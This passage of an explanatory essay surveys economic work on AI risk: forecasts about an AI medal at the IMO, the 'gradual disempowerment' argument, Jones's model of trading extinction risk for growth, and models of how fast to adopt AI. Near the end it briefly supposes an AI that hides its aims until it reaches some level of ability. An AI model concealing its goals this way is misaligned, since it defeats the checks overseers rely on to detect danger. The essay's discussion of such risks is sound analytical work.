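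Yudkowsky had thought an AI medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who had considered them equally reliable should now favor Yudkowsky by about two to one on similar questions. The result is weak evidence about takeoff, since both had expected the AI to fail. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems the AI solved happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, so the medal was poor evidence of a leap in ability.

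### Growth while people lose influence

Catastrophe might also come gradually. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, each step may look sensible because the AI is cheaper or better, but each step also weakens the pressure to look after people.

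A government that raises most of its money by taxing wages has a strong reason to keep its people educated, healthy and willing to work. If most of the money came from a few data center owners instead, it would have more reason to please them. Those owners can spend their profits lobbying for rules that let AI replace more people, so people who lose economic influence lose political influence too, and this could happen while output grows rapidly.

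A possible reply is that pensioners do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have secure incomes and great political power because they own assets and vote. People who no longer worked could keep their assets and votes too. They could also have their own AI systems to explain proposed laws, spot abuses and help them organize, provided the systems really served their users.

Pensioners show that people don't automatically lose influence when they stop working. But they live among workers who expect to be pensioners one day, and their governments still depend on those workers. No society has yet kept its promises to a whole population whose work it didn't need. Labor's share of income would be a better early sign of trouble than GDP, although it can fall for many other reasons.

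O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, go further and blame the pursuit of growth itself. They argue that competition for profit and speed works against safety, and that an economy aimed at endless growth would train AI to pursue growth too. The first claim is plausible, but the second is doubtful because developers train models on text and tasks, and a company's wish for profit doesn't automatically become its model's goal.

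### How much risk faster growth is worth

The Dallas Fed chart shows extinction as GDP per person falling to zero. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. (*American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.)

In Jones's simpler model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Jones stresses that he made up the 1 percent. Americans currently value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so a 1 percent risk is an expected loss of 6 percent of a year's consumption. Another year of AI gains 10 percent, so it is worth the risk. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the expected loss would be 12 percent and people should never start using AI.

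As people get richer, they have more to lose and need extra money less. In this model, they should stop risking extinction for growth once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If γ is 1, they should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and running a 33 percent risk of extinction over that time. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk.

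Jones's second model assumes a one-time risk of extinction at the start, with ordinary growth of 2 percent a year as the alternative. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting in this model.

| γ | AI brings 10 percent growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10 percent growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
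| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

Infinite wealth is worth surprisingly little when γ is 2. Economists call the benefit a person gets from a year of living utility, and in Jones's model it is then:

utility = 7 − (1 ÷ consumption, measured in multiples of today's)

Utility is 6 today, would be 6.5 if consumption doubled, and can never exceed 7. Someone whose consumption would otherwise stay at today's level should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death to go from 6 to 7. Ordinary growth would provide about half of that benefit anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

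Longer life has no such ceiling. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which could justify a much larger gamble. The three Anthropic researchers put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. With γ at 2, growth alone would not justify a risk that large, but growth plus another century of life might.

These results depend on two assumptions in the model. It treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. It also gives everyone the same share of the extra consumption. A worker whose wages collapsed would get none of it unless someone shared the gains, and so would have no economic reason to accept any risk.

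### Adopting AI gradually

Jones's second model offers a choice between using AI and never using it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how fast to adopt a new technology. Each sector of the economy can switch to the technology, which grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors that have switched can't go back. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt it slowly at first and speed up as years pass without a disaster.

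Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful and that, if it is, a disaster arrives at a rate of 10 percent a year. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is harmful falls to 8.4 percent after ten years without a disaster and to 3.3 percent after 20, so more sectors can then safely switch to it.

Faster growth can be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. A more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and if its benefits will keep growing for decades, a short delay gives up only a small part of them. Private firms tend to adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear some of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector or, where those are impractical, a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

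Their model assumes that society learns about the danger over time, even if it barely uses the technology. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that many harms can be discovered only by using the technology. If so, society learns nothing about them by waiting, and faster adoption can be better.

For example, suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 40 percent chance that it is harmful and also does harm worth 3 in each period. Using it once loses 0.2 on average. If the first use reveals whether it is harmful, people can drop it if it is and keep it if it isn't. The second period is then worth 0.6 on average, which makes the trial worthwhile. If they can't drop it, the second period loses another 0.2 on average, and they should not have started.

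Gans's argument therefore works well for harms that people can notice and reverse, such as a bad hiring system or a flood of misinformation, but it fails for extinction because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

Yudkowsky's view is also a problem for Acemoglu and Lensman's model. In the model, a year without a disaster is evidence that a technology is safe, because a harmful one could have caused a disaster at any time. But if AI becomes dangerous only above some level of ability that it has not yet reached, or hides its aims until then, years without a disaster are almost no evidence about what comes later. Slower adoption would then help only if people used the time to study more capable systems under controlled conditions, and it would not be enough if companies kept building stronger models.
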